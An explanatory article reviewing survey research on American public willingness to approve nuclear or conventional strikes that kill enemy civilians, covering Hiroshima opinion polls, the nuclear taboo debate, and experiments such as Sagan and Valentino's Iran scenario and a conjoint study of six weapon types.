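# Public willingness to support nuclear strikes that kill enemy civilians

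## The question, its terms and the polls before 2013

Survey research on public support for nuclear strikes that kill enemy civilians is a small field, mostly the work of political scientists in the United States. Its best-known finding comes from a July 2015 survey designed by Scott Sagan of Stanford University and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth College. About 60% of the Americans sampled said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city, even one that killed two million civilians, to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino took the result to mean that Americans had not developed a moral taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing noncombatants.

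Specialists had not expected this. The Harvard Crimson (2017) quoted the Harvard professor Matthew Bunn calling it "shocking", and the survey's designers used the word "unsettling" in a newspaper column quoted in Truthout's *US Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*. In polls, approval of the 1945 atomic bombings had fallen from 85% to less than half in seventy years. According to *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2016), the Blavatnik School of Government's notice for a lecture on the survey, many scholars and political figures had read that decline as a sign that Americans now ruled out both using nuclear weapons and killing civilians.

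### Terms

Noncombatant immunity is the principle, in law and in just-war ethics (the tradition of moral thought about when and how people may fight), that civilians may never be the intended target of an attack. Bombing a city so that the deaths will shock a government into surrender, as in the Iran survey's scenario, clearly violates it. An indiscriminate attack is one that is not, or cannot be, aimed at a specific military target, such as a salvo of inaccurate rockets fired towards a town because there are troops somewhere in it. Attacks aimed at civilians and indiscriminate attacks are both unlawful, but a person might accept one and reject the other. Civilians also die in attacks of neither kind, as when a strike on an airfield destroys the houses beside it. The legal question is then whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

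First use means using nuclear weapons against an enemy that has not used them in the conflict. Nuclear retaliation means a nuclear strike in response to an enemy's nuclear strike. A retaliatory capability means having nuclear forces that can survive an attack and strike back, such as missile submarines hidden at sea. Someone can oppose every first use and still want their country to have a retaliatory capability. Nearly all the research in this field concerns first use, so its percentages are, by themselves, little guide to public views on retaliation.

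### How a survey experiment works

In an ordinary poll everyone answers the same question, while a survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to read different versions of a text. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference in the text is the cause.

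In this field the text is usually a mock news story about a war or an impending attack, with casualty estimates for each course of action and often the opinion of military leaders. In an invented example, a thousand people read that their country is at war and that its generals have proposed a nuclear strike on an enemy city in place of a ground offensive. Half of them read that the strike would kill 10,000 civilians, and the other half read that it would kill one million. If 60% of the first group and 48% of the second approve of the strike, then raising the death toll a hundredfold reduced support by 12 percentage points.

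How much of that could be luck? For two groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ in which shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ approve, the 95% margin of sampling error on the gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

which here comes to about 6 points. The real effect probably lies somewhere between 6 and 18 points. Had the gap been only 4 points, the experiment could not have told it from no effect at all.

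Researchers often ask about both preference and approval after presenting the same story. Preference is which option the respondent would choose, and approval is whether the respondent would approve if the leader had chosen the strike. Suppose that in the first invented group, 225 of the 500 people (45%) prefer the strike, while 300 (60%) would approve of it once ordered. The additional 75 people would approve of a strike they would not have chosen. Because some people respond this way, approval tends to be higher than preference. The well-known 60% in the Iran survey is an approval figure.

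How respondents are recruited also matters. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025), a poll on Hiroshima, used a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, which gives nearly every adult some chance of selection. YouGov, the firm that ran the Iran survey, uses an opt-in panel of people who volunteered to take surveys. YouGov (2026) describes the usual correction, in which the firm picks respondents to resemble the population and then weights their answers by traits such as gender, age, race, education, region and past vote. This works to the extent that those traits capture whatever makes volunteers unusual, and the formula above does not account for any remaining bias. Such bias would mainly distort estimates of the level of support, such as a figure of 60%. It would have less effect on the gap between two randomly assigned groups, unless volunteers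 also react to the text differently from other people.

In *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, the Italian researchers Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) observe that mock news stories stir strong emotion and include highly influential details, such as the generals' view, so it is hard to know how far the answers are the respondents' own. The experimenters reply that a news story on a screen carries far less urgency than a real war, so their studies, if anything, underestimate how far people would go. Battistelli and Farruggia try to reconcile the two camps by saying that ordinary polls measure detached opinion, while experiments measure something more involved and emotional. That may well be right, but it leaves open which of the two a president would meet in an actual crisis.

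### American opinion of Hiroshima, 1945 to 2025

Before the experiments, most evidence about public attitudes to nuclear attack came from polls about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Gallup (2005) gives the question in its first poll as "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" and the result as 85% approval and 10% disapproval. It dates the interviews to 10–15 August 1945, but a separate Gallup retrospective dates the same poll two weeks later, after the emperor had announced the surrender. If the later date is correct, respondents were judging a weapon that seemed to have just ended the war.

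When Gallup returned to the subject in 1990, it first reminded people of the bombings and then asked whether, "looking back", they approved. Other pollsters worded the question differently. A 2009 Quinnipiac University poll of more than 2,400 voters asked whether the United States had done the right thing, according to HeraldNet's *Most Americans support WWII atomic bombings, poll says*. The Pew Research Center asked in 2015 and June 2025 whether the bombing was justified.

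| Year | Question | In favour (%) | Against (%) | Unsure or no opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Approve of using "the new atomic bomb" | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| 1990 | Approve, looking back | 53 | 41 | 6 |
| 1991 | Approve, looking back | 53 | 41 | 6 |
| 1994 | Approve, looking back | 55 | 39 | 6 |
| 1995 | Approve, looking back | 59 | 35 | 6 |
| 2005 | Approve, looking back | 57 | 38 | 5 |
| 2009 | Right thing or wrong | 61 | 22 | 16 |
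| 2015 | Justified or not | 56 | 34 | Not offered |
| 2025 | Justified, not justified or not sure | 35 | 31 | 33 |

Approval of the bombing has not declined steadily, though people often describe it that way. It dropped by 32 points at some point in the 45 years between Gallup's first two readings, then stayed within a few points of the new level for a quarter of a century. Pew Research Center's figure fell from 56% in 2015 to 35% in 2025, but between those polls Pew added "not sure" as an answer and moved most of its interviewing from the telephone to the web. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share calling the bombing justified fell less, from 62% to 53%. Approval was already below half in YouGov's panel before 2025. The most popular answer drew 45% when YouGov (2016) asked whether President Truman made the right or the wrong decision, and 39% when YouGov (2020) asked whether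 the decision was right or wrong.

Among the 2025 respondents, 51% of men said the bombing was justified, compared with 20% of women. Another 43% of women were unsure. Of Republicans and people who lean Republican, 51% called it justified, compared with 23% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Adults under 30 were more likely to call it unjustified (44%) than justified (27%).

In late 1945, the pollster Elmo Roper ran a survey for *Fortune* that was more informative than a yes-or-no question because it let people choose among four courses of action. One was a demonstration strike, which meant dropping one bomb on an unpopulated area as a warning, then bombing cities only if Japan still refused to surrender. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, compares the answers with those from a 2015 repeat of the question. Sagan and Sinclair (2024), in *What do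 Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, put the question to 2,000 people again.

| What the United States should have done | 1945 (%) | 2015 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used many more bombs before Japan could surrender | 22.7 | 2.9 | Not given |
| Used the two bombs on cities, as it did | 53.5 | 28.5 | 19.4 |
| Made a demonstration strike first | 13.8 | 31.6 | 20.9 |
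| Used no atomic bombs | 4.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |

In the 1945 poll (dated in the top row), nearly a quarter of Americans regretted that the war had ended before their country could drop more bombs. Yet the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* reports that in October of the same year, nearly 70% said atomic weapons should never be used again. Even in 1945, large majorities could endorse a particular nuclear attack while rejecting nuclear attack in general.

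### The nuclear taboo

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, did the most to explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) began with cases that the usual explanation, fear of retaliation, does not cover. The United States had a nuclear monopoly and then a vast lead for about a decade after 1945, but did not use its nuclear weapons in that time. It later lost in Vietnam without using them. Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Non-nuclear states have also repeatedly attacked nuclear ones, as China did in Korea and Argentina did in the Falklands, apparently without expecting a nuclear response.

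Her answer was a nuclear taboo, a moral norm that makes first use unthinkable whatever the military gain. She defines the taboo as a belief about what is right, distinct from non-use itself. It restrains leaders and also changes how they classify weapons, so that they see nuclear arms as "weapons of mass destruction" rather than as ordinary parts of the arsenal. She argued that the record makes no sense without the taboo, though she did not claim that it explains every case or even most of the restraint. The law is less settled. She notes that the World Court in 1996 found nuclear use "generally" unlawful but could not decide whether that held for a state whose survival was at stake.

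She tested her explanation against its rivals by reading the records of what American officials said to one another. If practical considerations had decided everything, the officials should have discussed little besides stockpiles, targets and escalation. A taboo should also show up in the records, where officials might treat other people's revulsion as a drawback of using nuclear weapons, or say that using them was simply wrong.

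In 1945 she found almost none of this. The bomb looked like an extension of the firebombing already under way, and anyone with doubts had to make the case against it. By the Korean War that had begun to change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had practical objections. There were too few bombs and few good targets, and an indecisive strike risked weakening deterrence elsewhere. But a State Department official warned in November 1950 that the world saw the atomic bomb as "a peculiar monster", and Truman later said of the plans to bomb Chinese cities, "I could not bring myself to order the slaughter of 25 ...".

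The best evidence for the taboo comes from Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, because he wanted it gone. In March 1953 he told his National Security Council that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, conceded at the same meeting that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". They were talking in private, and neither had a motive to invent a constraint he resented. But the episode does not fully support the thesis, because that May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks collapsed. The talks succeeded, so no one found out whether the taboo would have held.

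The decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam is harder to explain on practical grounds. There were plenty of targets, such as ports, bridges, railways and airfields, and McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had counted for very little. Tannenwald acknowledges that officials did have one practical concern, a wider war with China. In her 2007 book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, she also asks why the United States did not use a small nuclear weapon in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi troops in open desert, where few civilians would have died and Iraq could not have responded in kind.

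Some scholars accept the pattern but think "taboo" is too strong a word for it. In their view, which Battistelli and Farruggia summarise, restraint is a tradition that rests on precedent and on each state's expectation that others will also hold back. A government that follows a tradition because it benefits from doing so may drop it when the benefits end, whereas a real taboo should keep a government from even calculating them.

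Tannenwald cites the shift in world opinion since 1945 as part of her evidence that the norm exists, and Dulles said that other people's opinion held him back. Surveys of the public can test whether ordinary people feel the revulsion that officials attributed to them. But most of Tannenwald's evidence is about officials, whose own feelings these surveys can't measure.

### What the decline can show

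Americans today judge the 1945 bombings more harshly than Americans did at the time, as one would expect if a nuclear taboo had spread through society. Opinion of the weapon itself has also reversed. In August 1945, 69% of Americans told Gallup that the development of the atomic bomb was a good thing, but by 1998, 61% called it a bad thing. Other writers, including Steven Pinker and Neta Crawford, attributed the declining willingness to use nuclear weapons to a growing acceptance of noncombatant immunity. This was a reasonable inference from the data available at the time.

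Other changes could also explain the decline. Japan was a hated enemy in 1945 but is now a treaty ally that the United States has promised to defend, with nuclear forces if necessary (Arms Control Today, *Japan, on A-Bomb Anniversary, Recommits to Disarmament*). Someone who regrets the bombing of a country that is now friendly might still support a nuclear strike on Tehran or Pyongyang. Many respondents also know little about the bombings. In a 1995 poll described by the Association for Asian Studies, 35% of Americans did not know that Hiroshima was the target of the first atomic bomb, and 60% did not know that Truman had authorised the bombings.

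The polls also did not ask respondents to choose between the bomb and an invasion of Japan, which was the choice the American government believed it faced. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that this omission led to the Iran survey. A respondent in 2005 could disapprove of Hiroshima without consequences for anyone, so the questions may have understated people's willingness to use the bomb. They may also have overstated it, because respondents knew that the war ended days later, and Gallup found in 2005 that 80% believed the bombs had saved American lives. A president considering a strike cannot be sure of such a result, and some of the approval in the table may be approval of the outcome.

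In 2024, Sagan and Sinclair tried to restore some of the missing pressure by reminding respondents who had chosen "no atomic bombs" that Japan had refused to surrender, then asking them again. Of this group, 45.8% (about 17% of the whole sample) now chose to end the war at once and let Japan keep its government. Another 19% of the group chose a demonstration strike, and about a tenth chose continued conventional bombing of cities. Among those who had first wanted a demonstration, 82% accepted nuclear or conventional attacks on cities once they read that the demonstration had failed. In the end, 41.3% of all respondents supported a nuclear attack on at least one city, 51.25% supported attacking cities by some means, and more than a quarter were undecided.

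Sagan and Sinclair conclude that Americans hold no strong nuclear taboo. Their results show that much of the opposition to Hiroshima is weakly held, but the follow-up questions went only to people who had chosen restraint. Nobody who had endorsed the two bombs read a reminder about the dead and got a chance to reconsider, so the procedure could raise support for the bombing but could hardly lower it. Their statement that most Americans remain supportive of the attacks is also hard to reconcile with the figure of 41.3%, which is not a majority.

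Approval of Hiroshima would not refute Tannenwald, because by her own account no nuclear taboo existed in 1945. A person could consistently excuse Truman and still think any first use today unthinkable. To find out whether people do think first use unthinkable today, researchers had to ask about a present-day war.

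## Nuclear or conventional: experiments on the choice of weapon since 2013

Before Sagan and Valentino wrote the Iran story, they tested a smaller case with Press. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) asked Americans whether the United States should attack terrorists with conventional or nuclear weapons. The three expected strong resistance to the nuclear option and planned to measure how much more useful it had to be before people reluctantly accepted it. "We found you barely have to put a finger on the scale," one of them said in Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*.

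### Taboo, usefulness or precedent

The respondents read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda affiliate with nuclear technology stolen from Russia. YouGov supplied five groups of about 150 people each. With groups that small, the margin of sampling error on the difference between any two is about 11 percentage points when opinion is evenly split, so the experiment could detect only large effects.

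Press and colleagues tested three explanations for why a person might reject the nuclear strike. People who hold a nuclear taboo of the kind Tannenwald described should reject the strike when it works no better than a conventional one, and keep rejecting it as its advantage grows. People who care only about military usefulness should have no preference between two equally effective strikes, but should choose the nuclear one as soon as it is more likely to destroy the target. Finally, people might fear that an American nuclear strike today would set a precedent, making it easier for another state to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies later. They should reject a nuclear strike that has no advantage over a conventional one, but might accept one if the present danger were great enough.

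A weak moral aversion to using nuclear weapons would produce much the same pattern as fear of setting a precedent, since in both cases people are reluctant at first but then accept their use. Distinguishing the two requires knowing why opponents object.

People were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were better than conventional weapons at destroying the target. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use, which has few of the features of "unthinkable" behaviour. Those who opposed it seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent.

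Political scientists often describe this kind of dispute with two terms from James March and Johan Olsen. People following a logic of appropriateness ask what someone in their position ought to do in such a situation, while people following a logic of consequences ask which option will turn out best. A taboo belongs to the logic of appropriateness, while military usefulness and fear of a precedent belong to the logic of consequences. On that reading, the results of *Atomic Aversion* almost entirely support the logic of consequences.

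Answers that cite precedent may be hard to classify, though. Breaking a tradition of restraint is a loss only if the tradition is worth something, and people may value it partly for moral reasons. They may also prefer to give a stranger a reason that sounds hard-headed. Why people object matters for policy because, as *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) argues, different explanations of non-use lead to radically different expectations about its future, especially in a world of precision nuclear weapons. Someone who objects to nuclear weapons as such has reason to oppose even a small, accurate warhead fired at a remote bunker, but someone who objects only to the number of dead has little.

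The story also gave respondents about as good a reason to support nuclear use as a peacetime public is likely to hear. Terrorists might get a bomb if the attack failed, and the enemy had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Later experiments with similar targets also found considerable support. Joshua Schwartz, writing in Lawfare, describes surveys in the United States and India about a war with Iran and about a terrorist group with a deeply buried atomic weapons laboratory. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use, even when a foreign country carried out the attack. None of these targets had nuclear weapons either.

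### Six weapons and one factory

An experiment with one nuclear and one conventional option can't show whether people object to nuclear weapons in particular or to any weapon with a bad reputation. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin 2026) offered respondents six kinds of weapon in a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an option at once and estimates the effect of each. The 1,046 American respondents took the survey in January 2023 through Prolific, another opt-in online panel. Quotas matched the sample to the population by age, sex and ethnicity.

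In the scenario, Japan is fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the American military is considering a strike on a factory that makes weapons for enemy warships. A random draw set four features of each strike:

- the factory was Chinese or Russian;
- the weapon was cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear (cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over an area);
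- the chance of destroying the factory and the surrounding area was 65% or 95%;
- the attack would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes. For each pair, they rated both strikes from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), then said which they would choose if they had to pick one. Because the strikes' features were drawn independently, the nuclear strikes were described, on average, as just as deadly and reliable as the conventional ones. A difference in their ratings must therefore come from the word "nuclear" and whatever respondents associated with it.

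Allison and colleagues deliberately left the death tolls vague, because exact figures are seldom known in advance and because they worried that precise numbers would cause psychic numbing, the tendency for concern to grow far more slowly than the number of lives at stake. They treat the deaths as civilian casualties, but the description of each strike mentions only "people". Since the munitions factory is a military target, the experiment tests whether people accept deaths caused by striking such a target, not whether they would approve of an attack aimed at civilians.

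The baseline for the estimates below is a conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65% chance of success and "some" deaths. Its predicted rating is 2.84, slightly below the neutral point of 3. Each row gives the average change in the rating when one feature of the strike changes.

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval (points on the five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 |
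| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| Chinese target instead of Russian | −0.03 |

The difference between Chinese and Russian targets and the small lead of cyber over conventional weapons on this measure could easily be due to chance, but the other effects are too large for that. The big drop comes between cluster munitions and chemical weapons. The law doesn't fully explain the ranking. Most countries have banned cluster munitions, yet respondents treated them much more like ordinary bombs than like chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons came last, although the United States belongs to no treaty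 that bans them.

Hardly any strike was popular. Adding up the effects for each of the 72 possible combinations gives a highest total of only 3.08, for a reliable cyber attack on Russia with few deaths.

### Comparing two strikes

Suppose the president has two plans for the Russian factory. The conventional plan has a 65% chance of working and would kill "a massive amount of" people. The nuclear plan has a 95% chance of working and would kill only "some". On these estimates, the predicted ratings are

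$$\text{conventional: } 2.840-0.571=2.27$$

$$\text{nuclear: } 2.840-0.909+0.179=2.11$$

The conventional plan gets the higher rating even though it kills far more people and is seven times as likely to fail. Anyone who cared only about the stated outcomes would choose the nuclear plan. The gap in ratings is small (0.16 points), but it grows to 0.22 in a version of the model that lets the effect of deaths vary by weapon.

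In the experiment by Allison and colleagues, the type of weapon mattered more than respondents said it did. Changing it from conventional to nuclear lowered a strike's rating by 0.91 points, while going from the fewest deaths to the most lowered it by 0.57. Allison and colleagues write that casualties had the strongest influence, but they base this on what respondents reported. 71% called the number of casualties very important, while 58% said the type of weapon had been very influential. Deaths might have mattered more than the weapon if the death tolls had been different, since "a massive amount" is vague and two million deaths might have lowered the ratings further.

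Respondents also tended to reject nuclear weapons when they had to choose between two strikes. They picked the nuclear strike over a randomly selected alternative 32.7% of the time. They could not turn down both options, and the alternative was sometimes a chemical or biological weapon, so this figure does not mean that a third of Americans want nuclear strikes. When the choice was between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65% chance, respondents chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time. The three researchers, in *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, their summary for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, take this to mean that using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would do immediate political damage however well the weapons worked.

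Respondents would also accept a lower chance of success to save lives. They were 23 percentage points more likely to choose a strike with a 65% chance of success and few deaths than one with a 95% chance and a massive death toll.

The effect of the death toll also depended on the weapon. Raising the toll from "some" to "massive" lowered the rating of a conventional strike by 0.72 points but that of a nuclear strike by only 0.30. Allison and colleagues suggest that people already assume a nuclear strike will kill indiscriminately, so they learn less from the stated toll. The limits of the scale may also explain the difference. The predicted rating for an unreliable nuclear strike with massive deaths is about 1.5 on a scale whose lowest point is 1, and people who already strongly disapprove cannot rate the strike any lower.

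### Why the results differ from those of 2013

In *Atomic Aversion*, a military advantage greatly increased support for the nuclear option. Effectiveness mattered much less in the conjoint experiment, where raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% added only about 0.15 points to the rating of a nuclear strike, compared with 0.27 for a conventional one.

Allison and colleagues point to the longer list of options, which included several alternatives to nuclear weapons, and to the choice of enemy. Russia and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and support for nuclear use has generally been lower in surveys about nuclear-armed opponents than in surveys about opponents without nuclear weapons. The timing may also have mattered. In December 2022, a month before the survey, 69% of Americans reported anxiety about nuclear war amid Russia's threats over Ukraine.

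The most important difference may be what happens if the strike fails. If it misses the weapons factory, enemy warships in a dispute over resources keep getting supplies, whereas if it misses the terrorist group, the group may get to use a nuclear weapon. A 30-point improvement in the odds matters much more in the terrorist case, so even respondents with the same aversion to nuclear weapons could answer the two surveys very differently. Allison and colleagues acknowledge that effectiveness might count for more after an attack on American territory. No experiment has yet tested this by putting both sets of stakes into one design.

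Allison and colleagues think fear of retaliation was a secondary concern for respondents who disliked nuclear strikes. They asked whether China would respond with a significant counterattack, and large majorities expected one whatever the weapon, including 87.1% for conventional strikes and 87.6% for chemical ones. Respondents thought cluster munitions were the most likely to provoke a counterattack, yet disliked them much less than nuclear weapons. These answers are good evidence of how likely respondents thought retaliation was, but the survey did not ask how severe they expected it to be. A respondent could be certain that China would respond to either a conventional or a nuclear attack, but expect missiles on an airbase after the first and the loss of Los Angeles after the second.

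### Gas or the bomb

Chemical weapons come above nuclear ones in the 2026 ranking. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) found the opposite in an earlier experiment, reported in *The lesser evil?*. In spring 2021 they surveyed 2,350 adults in the United States and Britain and kept the 2,138 who passed two simple attention checks.

In their story, North Korea had invaded the South. An American and British coalition had driven the invaders back and was now advancing slowly into the North with heavy losses. Earlier air strikes had destroyed North Korea's nuclear warheads, chemical stockpiles and ballistic missiles, so respondents had less reason to worry about retaliation. The coalition's commander then proposed to force the North to surrender by attacking its army from the air. The proposal was for a conventional bombing campaign, nuclear strikes or chemical strikes, depending on the version,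 and the commander always believed it would work.

Of those who read about conventional bombing, 43% approved, compared with 21% for nuclear strikes and 14% for chemical strikes. The order was the same in both countries.

To test whether people opposed chemical strikes because they had an exaggerated idea of what gas can do, Smetana and colleagues asked respondents how many civilians would die. The estimates were consistently higher for nuclear strikes than for chemical ones, yet respondents were more opposed to chemical strikes.

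A second survey, of 596 people, asked for direct comparisons between nuclear and chemical weapons. Most respondents called the two equally unethical and equally repugnant. Among those who saw a legal difference, more thought nuclear use was the more serious violation. The clearest contrast was in who people associated with each weapon. More than twice as many people associated "rogue states" with chemical weapons as with nuclear weapons, and a majority linked chemical weapons more closely to terrorism. Respondents associated "modern, powerful countries" mostly with nuclear weapons (60%, against 6% for chemical weapons).

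Smetana and colleagues suggest that people object to gas because using it would conflict with their sense of what kind of country theirs is. If so, the objection follows the logic of appropriateness almost entirely, since it has little to do with what the weapon does. But the evidence is indirect, because different people made these associations and judged the strikes in the main experiment. So nobody knows whether those who connect gas with rogue states also reject it most firmly.

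Allison and colleagues cite research finding that many self-described believers in the chemical taboo were "insincere", meaning that they privately supported breaking it. If people feel more pressure to condemn chemical weapons than nuclear weapons, direct questions will make the chemical taboo look stronger than it is, and this bias could easily account for a gap of seven points.

Two differences between the surveys may explain why gas fared worse than nuclear weapons in 2021 but better in 2023. Allison and colleagues note that their survey did not prompt respondents to think of rogue states, whereas the enemy in the earlier one was North Korea. The risk of retaliation also differed, because North Korea had lost its arsenal while Russia and China still had theirs, which would count against the nuclear option in particular.

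How the weapons were presented may also matter. In the Korean story, each person judged a single weapon, so a gut reaction to poison might decide the answer. In the conjoint experiment, people read short summaries of all six weapons and then rated strikes in pairs, which makes it easier to notice that a nuclear weapon is more destructive. No one has tested this explanation, but it would account for the second survey by Smetana and colleagues, where the preference against gas mostly disappeared once people compared the two weapons directly.

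Neither experiment found a large difference between gas and nuclear weapons: it was seven percentage points in the Korean story and 0.18 points on the five-point scale in the conjoint experiment. The difference between either weapon and conventional bombing was at least three times as large. So the evidence that people distinguish conventional from unconventional weapons is much better than the evidence that they rank unconventional weapons in any particular order.

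### When deaths and effectiveness are equal

On paper, both of the later experiments hold deaths and effectiveness equal and still find a substantial aversion to nuclear weapons. It halves approval in the Korean war and costs nearly a full point in the conjoint experiment. (Sagan and Valentino made a similar comparison in the Iran survey, by adding a version with a conventional bombing.)

One objection is that respondents may not believe what the story tells them about deaths. If it says a nuclear strike will kill "some" people, they may suspect that the true number is much higher. Smetana and colleagues found that respondents expected more deaths from nuclear strikes than from conventional bombing, most clearly when the story gave no estimate. An apparent aversion to nuclear weapons could therefore be an aversion to the deaths people expect them to cause.

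A private suspicion that the bomb will kill more people than stated probably explains some of the aversion, but not most of it in the Korean case. Approval there did not detectably change as the stated toll ranged from 25,000–40,000 civilians to 100,000–160,000, so this suspicion can hardly have cut approval from 43% to 21%.

The objection has more force in the conjoint experiment, where respondents did react to the death toll. If they all read "some" deaths in a nuclear strike as "a massive amount", the fair comparison is with a conventional strike that kills a massive number. At a 65% chance of success, that conventional strike scores 2.27 and the nuclear strike 1.93, so more than a third of the original penalty remains even on this generous assumption. The objection could still hold if people imagine a nuclear toll beyond anything "massive" means for conventional bombs, and some may.

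Besides deaths, people may also associate a nuclear weapon with fallout, or with the precedent that worried opponents in *Atomic Aversion*. The experiments did not hold these constant, and perhaps no experiment could, because it is hard to imagine a nuclear weapon without fallout or political consequences. The remaining aversion is therefore to nuclear weapons as people understand them, and it may mix moral revulsion with fears about the future.

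The public's aversion to nuclear weapons falls short of a taboo. About a fifth of respondents approved of nuclear strikes in the Korean war scenario, and in the conjoint experiment a better chance of destroying a factory raised the ratings of nuclear strikes a little. It would not have done so if every respondent had found nuclear use unthinkable.

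## The Iran and North Korea experiments: soldiers' lives against enemy civilians

The purpose of the attack in the Iran survey was to kill civilians, whereas civilian deaths in the experiments on the choice of weapon were a side effect.

### A war modelled on 1945

The sample was meant to represent American adults, and each person read a mock Associated Press article about the war. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) and Washington Monthly give the plot:

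1. The United States catches Iran violating its nuclear agreement and imposes severe sanctions.
2. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier in the Persian Gulf, killing 2,403 people.
3. Congress unanimously declares war. American air strikes destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, air defences and air force.
4. Iran refuses to surrender immediately and unconditionally, so the president orders an invasion to overthrow its government.
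5. A few months later the invasion has stalled, and 10,000 American soldiers are dead.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff then give the president two options, without saying which they favour. The army can fight on to Tehran, losing another 20,000 American lives, or the United States can attack Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, "deliberately killing civilians" in the hope of shocking the government into unconditional surrender.

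Most of this scenario comes from the Pacific war. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which the article never mentions, also followed American sanctions and killed 2,403 Americans. The demand for unconditional surrender and the choice between invading and bombing a city come from August 1945. Like Japan then, Iran has no nuclear weapons and little left to strike back with, so respondents had little reason to oppose the bombing out of fear of retaliation.

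The story that respondents read in 2015 was blunter than Truman, who told the American public in 1945 that Hiroshima was a military base. Respondents could not excuse the strike as an attack on a military target, or as necessary to avoid defeat. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), an article on later surveys that reused the story, points out that the United States would eventually win with or without the strike.

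Sagan and Valentino varied the attack on Mashhad. One group read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, another about a nuclear strike that would kill two million, and a third about a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000, roughly the toll of the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945. In a further version, the president could also end the war through a diplomatic settlement. The ground war would kill 20,000 Americans in every version.

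| Attack on Mashhad | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per soldier saved | Prefer the attack (%) | Approve if ordered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 5 | 55.6 | 59 |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 100 | 47.7 | 59 |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 5 | 67 | About 60 |
| Nuclear, with a settlement also on offer | 100,000 | 5 compared with invading; no soldiers saved compared with settling | 40.3 | Not given |

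### Ordinary bombs on a city

Two-thirds of those who read about the conventional bombing preferred it to the ground war, and Stanford News reports that more people approved of it than of the nuclear strikes. With the death toll fixed at 100,000, changing the weapon from conventional to nuclear lowered the share who preferred the attack by about 11 percentage points. That drop is small compared with the one Smetana and colleagues found in their Korean war scenario, where the same change halved approval.

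The result is therefore stronger evidence against a norm of noncombatant immunity than against a nuclear taboo. The word "nuclear" deterred about a sixth of those who would otherwise have chosen the attack, but most people accepted an attack aimed at civilians even when it involved no nuclear weapon. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange with critics, Sagan and Valentino repeat their judgement that Americans' commitment to noncombatant immunity "is shallow".

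The public's commitment to noncombatant immunity may be "shallow", but the experiment can't show how shallow. To measure how much the civilian deaths reduced support, the survey would have needed a version in which an equally useful attack killed only soldiers. If 95% of people had chosen that attack, then noncombatant immunity would have turned more than a quarter of the public against bombing Mashhad. A majority would still have favoured the bombing, which is the result Sagan and Valentino stress.

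### Twenty times as many deaths

Preference for the nuclear strike fell by 7.9 points when the toll rose from 100,000 to two million. Whether a gap of that size could be luck depends on how many people read each version. With groups as small as those in *Atomic Aversion*, it would prove nothing. For the gap to exceed its 95% margin of sampling error, each group of size $n$ must satisfy

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.556\times 0.444+0.477\times 0.523}{n}}<0.079$$

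which requires at least 306 people per group, and somewhat more once the firm weights the answers.

Later data make chance a less likely explanation for the lower support for the deadlier strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, which also varied the number of soldiers at risk, tested the two death tolls on new groups of about 200 people each in September 2024. With 20,000 soldiers at stake, 46% of people given the lower death toll preferred the nuclear strike, compared with 36% of those given the higher one. That 10-point gap only just exceeds its margin of error. Combining the results from all five levels of troop losses gives 1,010 people for each death toll, and support was 35% at the lower toll and 30% at the higher. This 5-point gap has a margin of error of 4 points, so it is probably real, but it is very small given the 1.9 million additional deaths.

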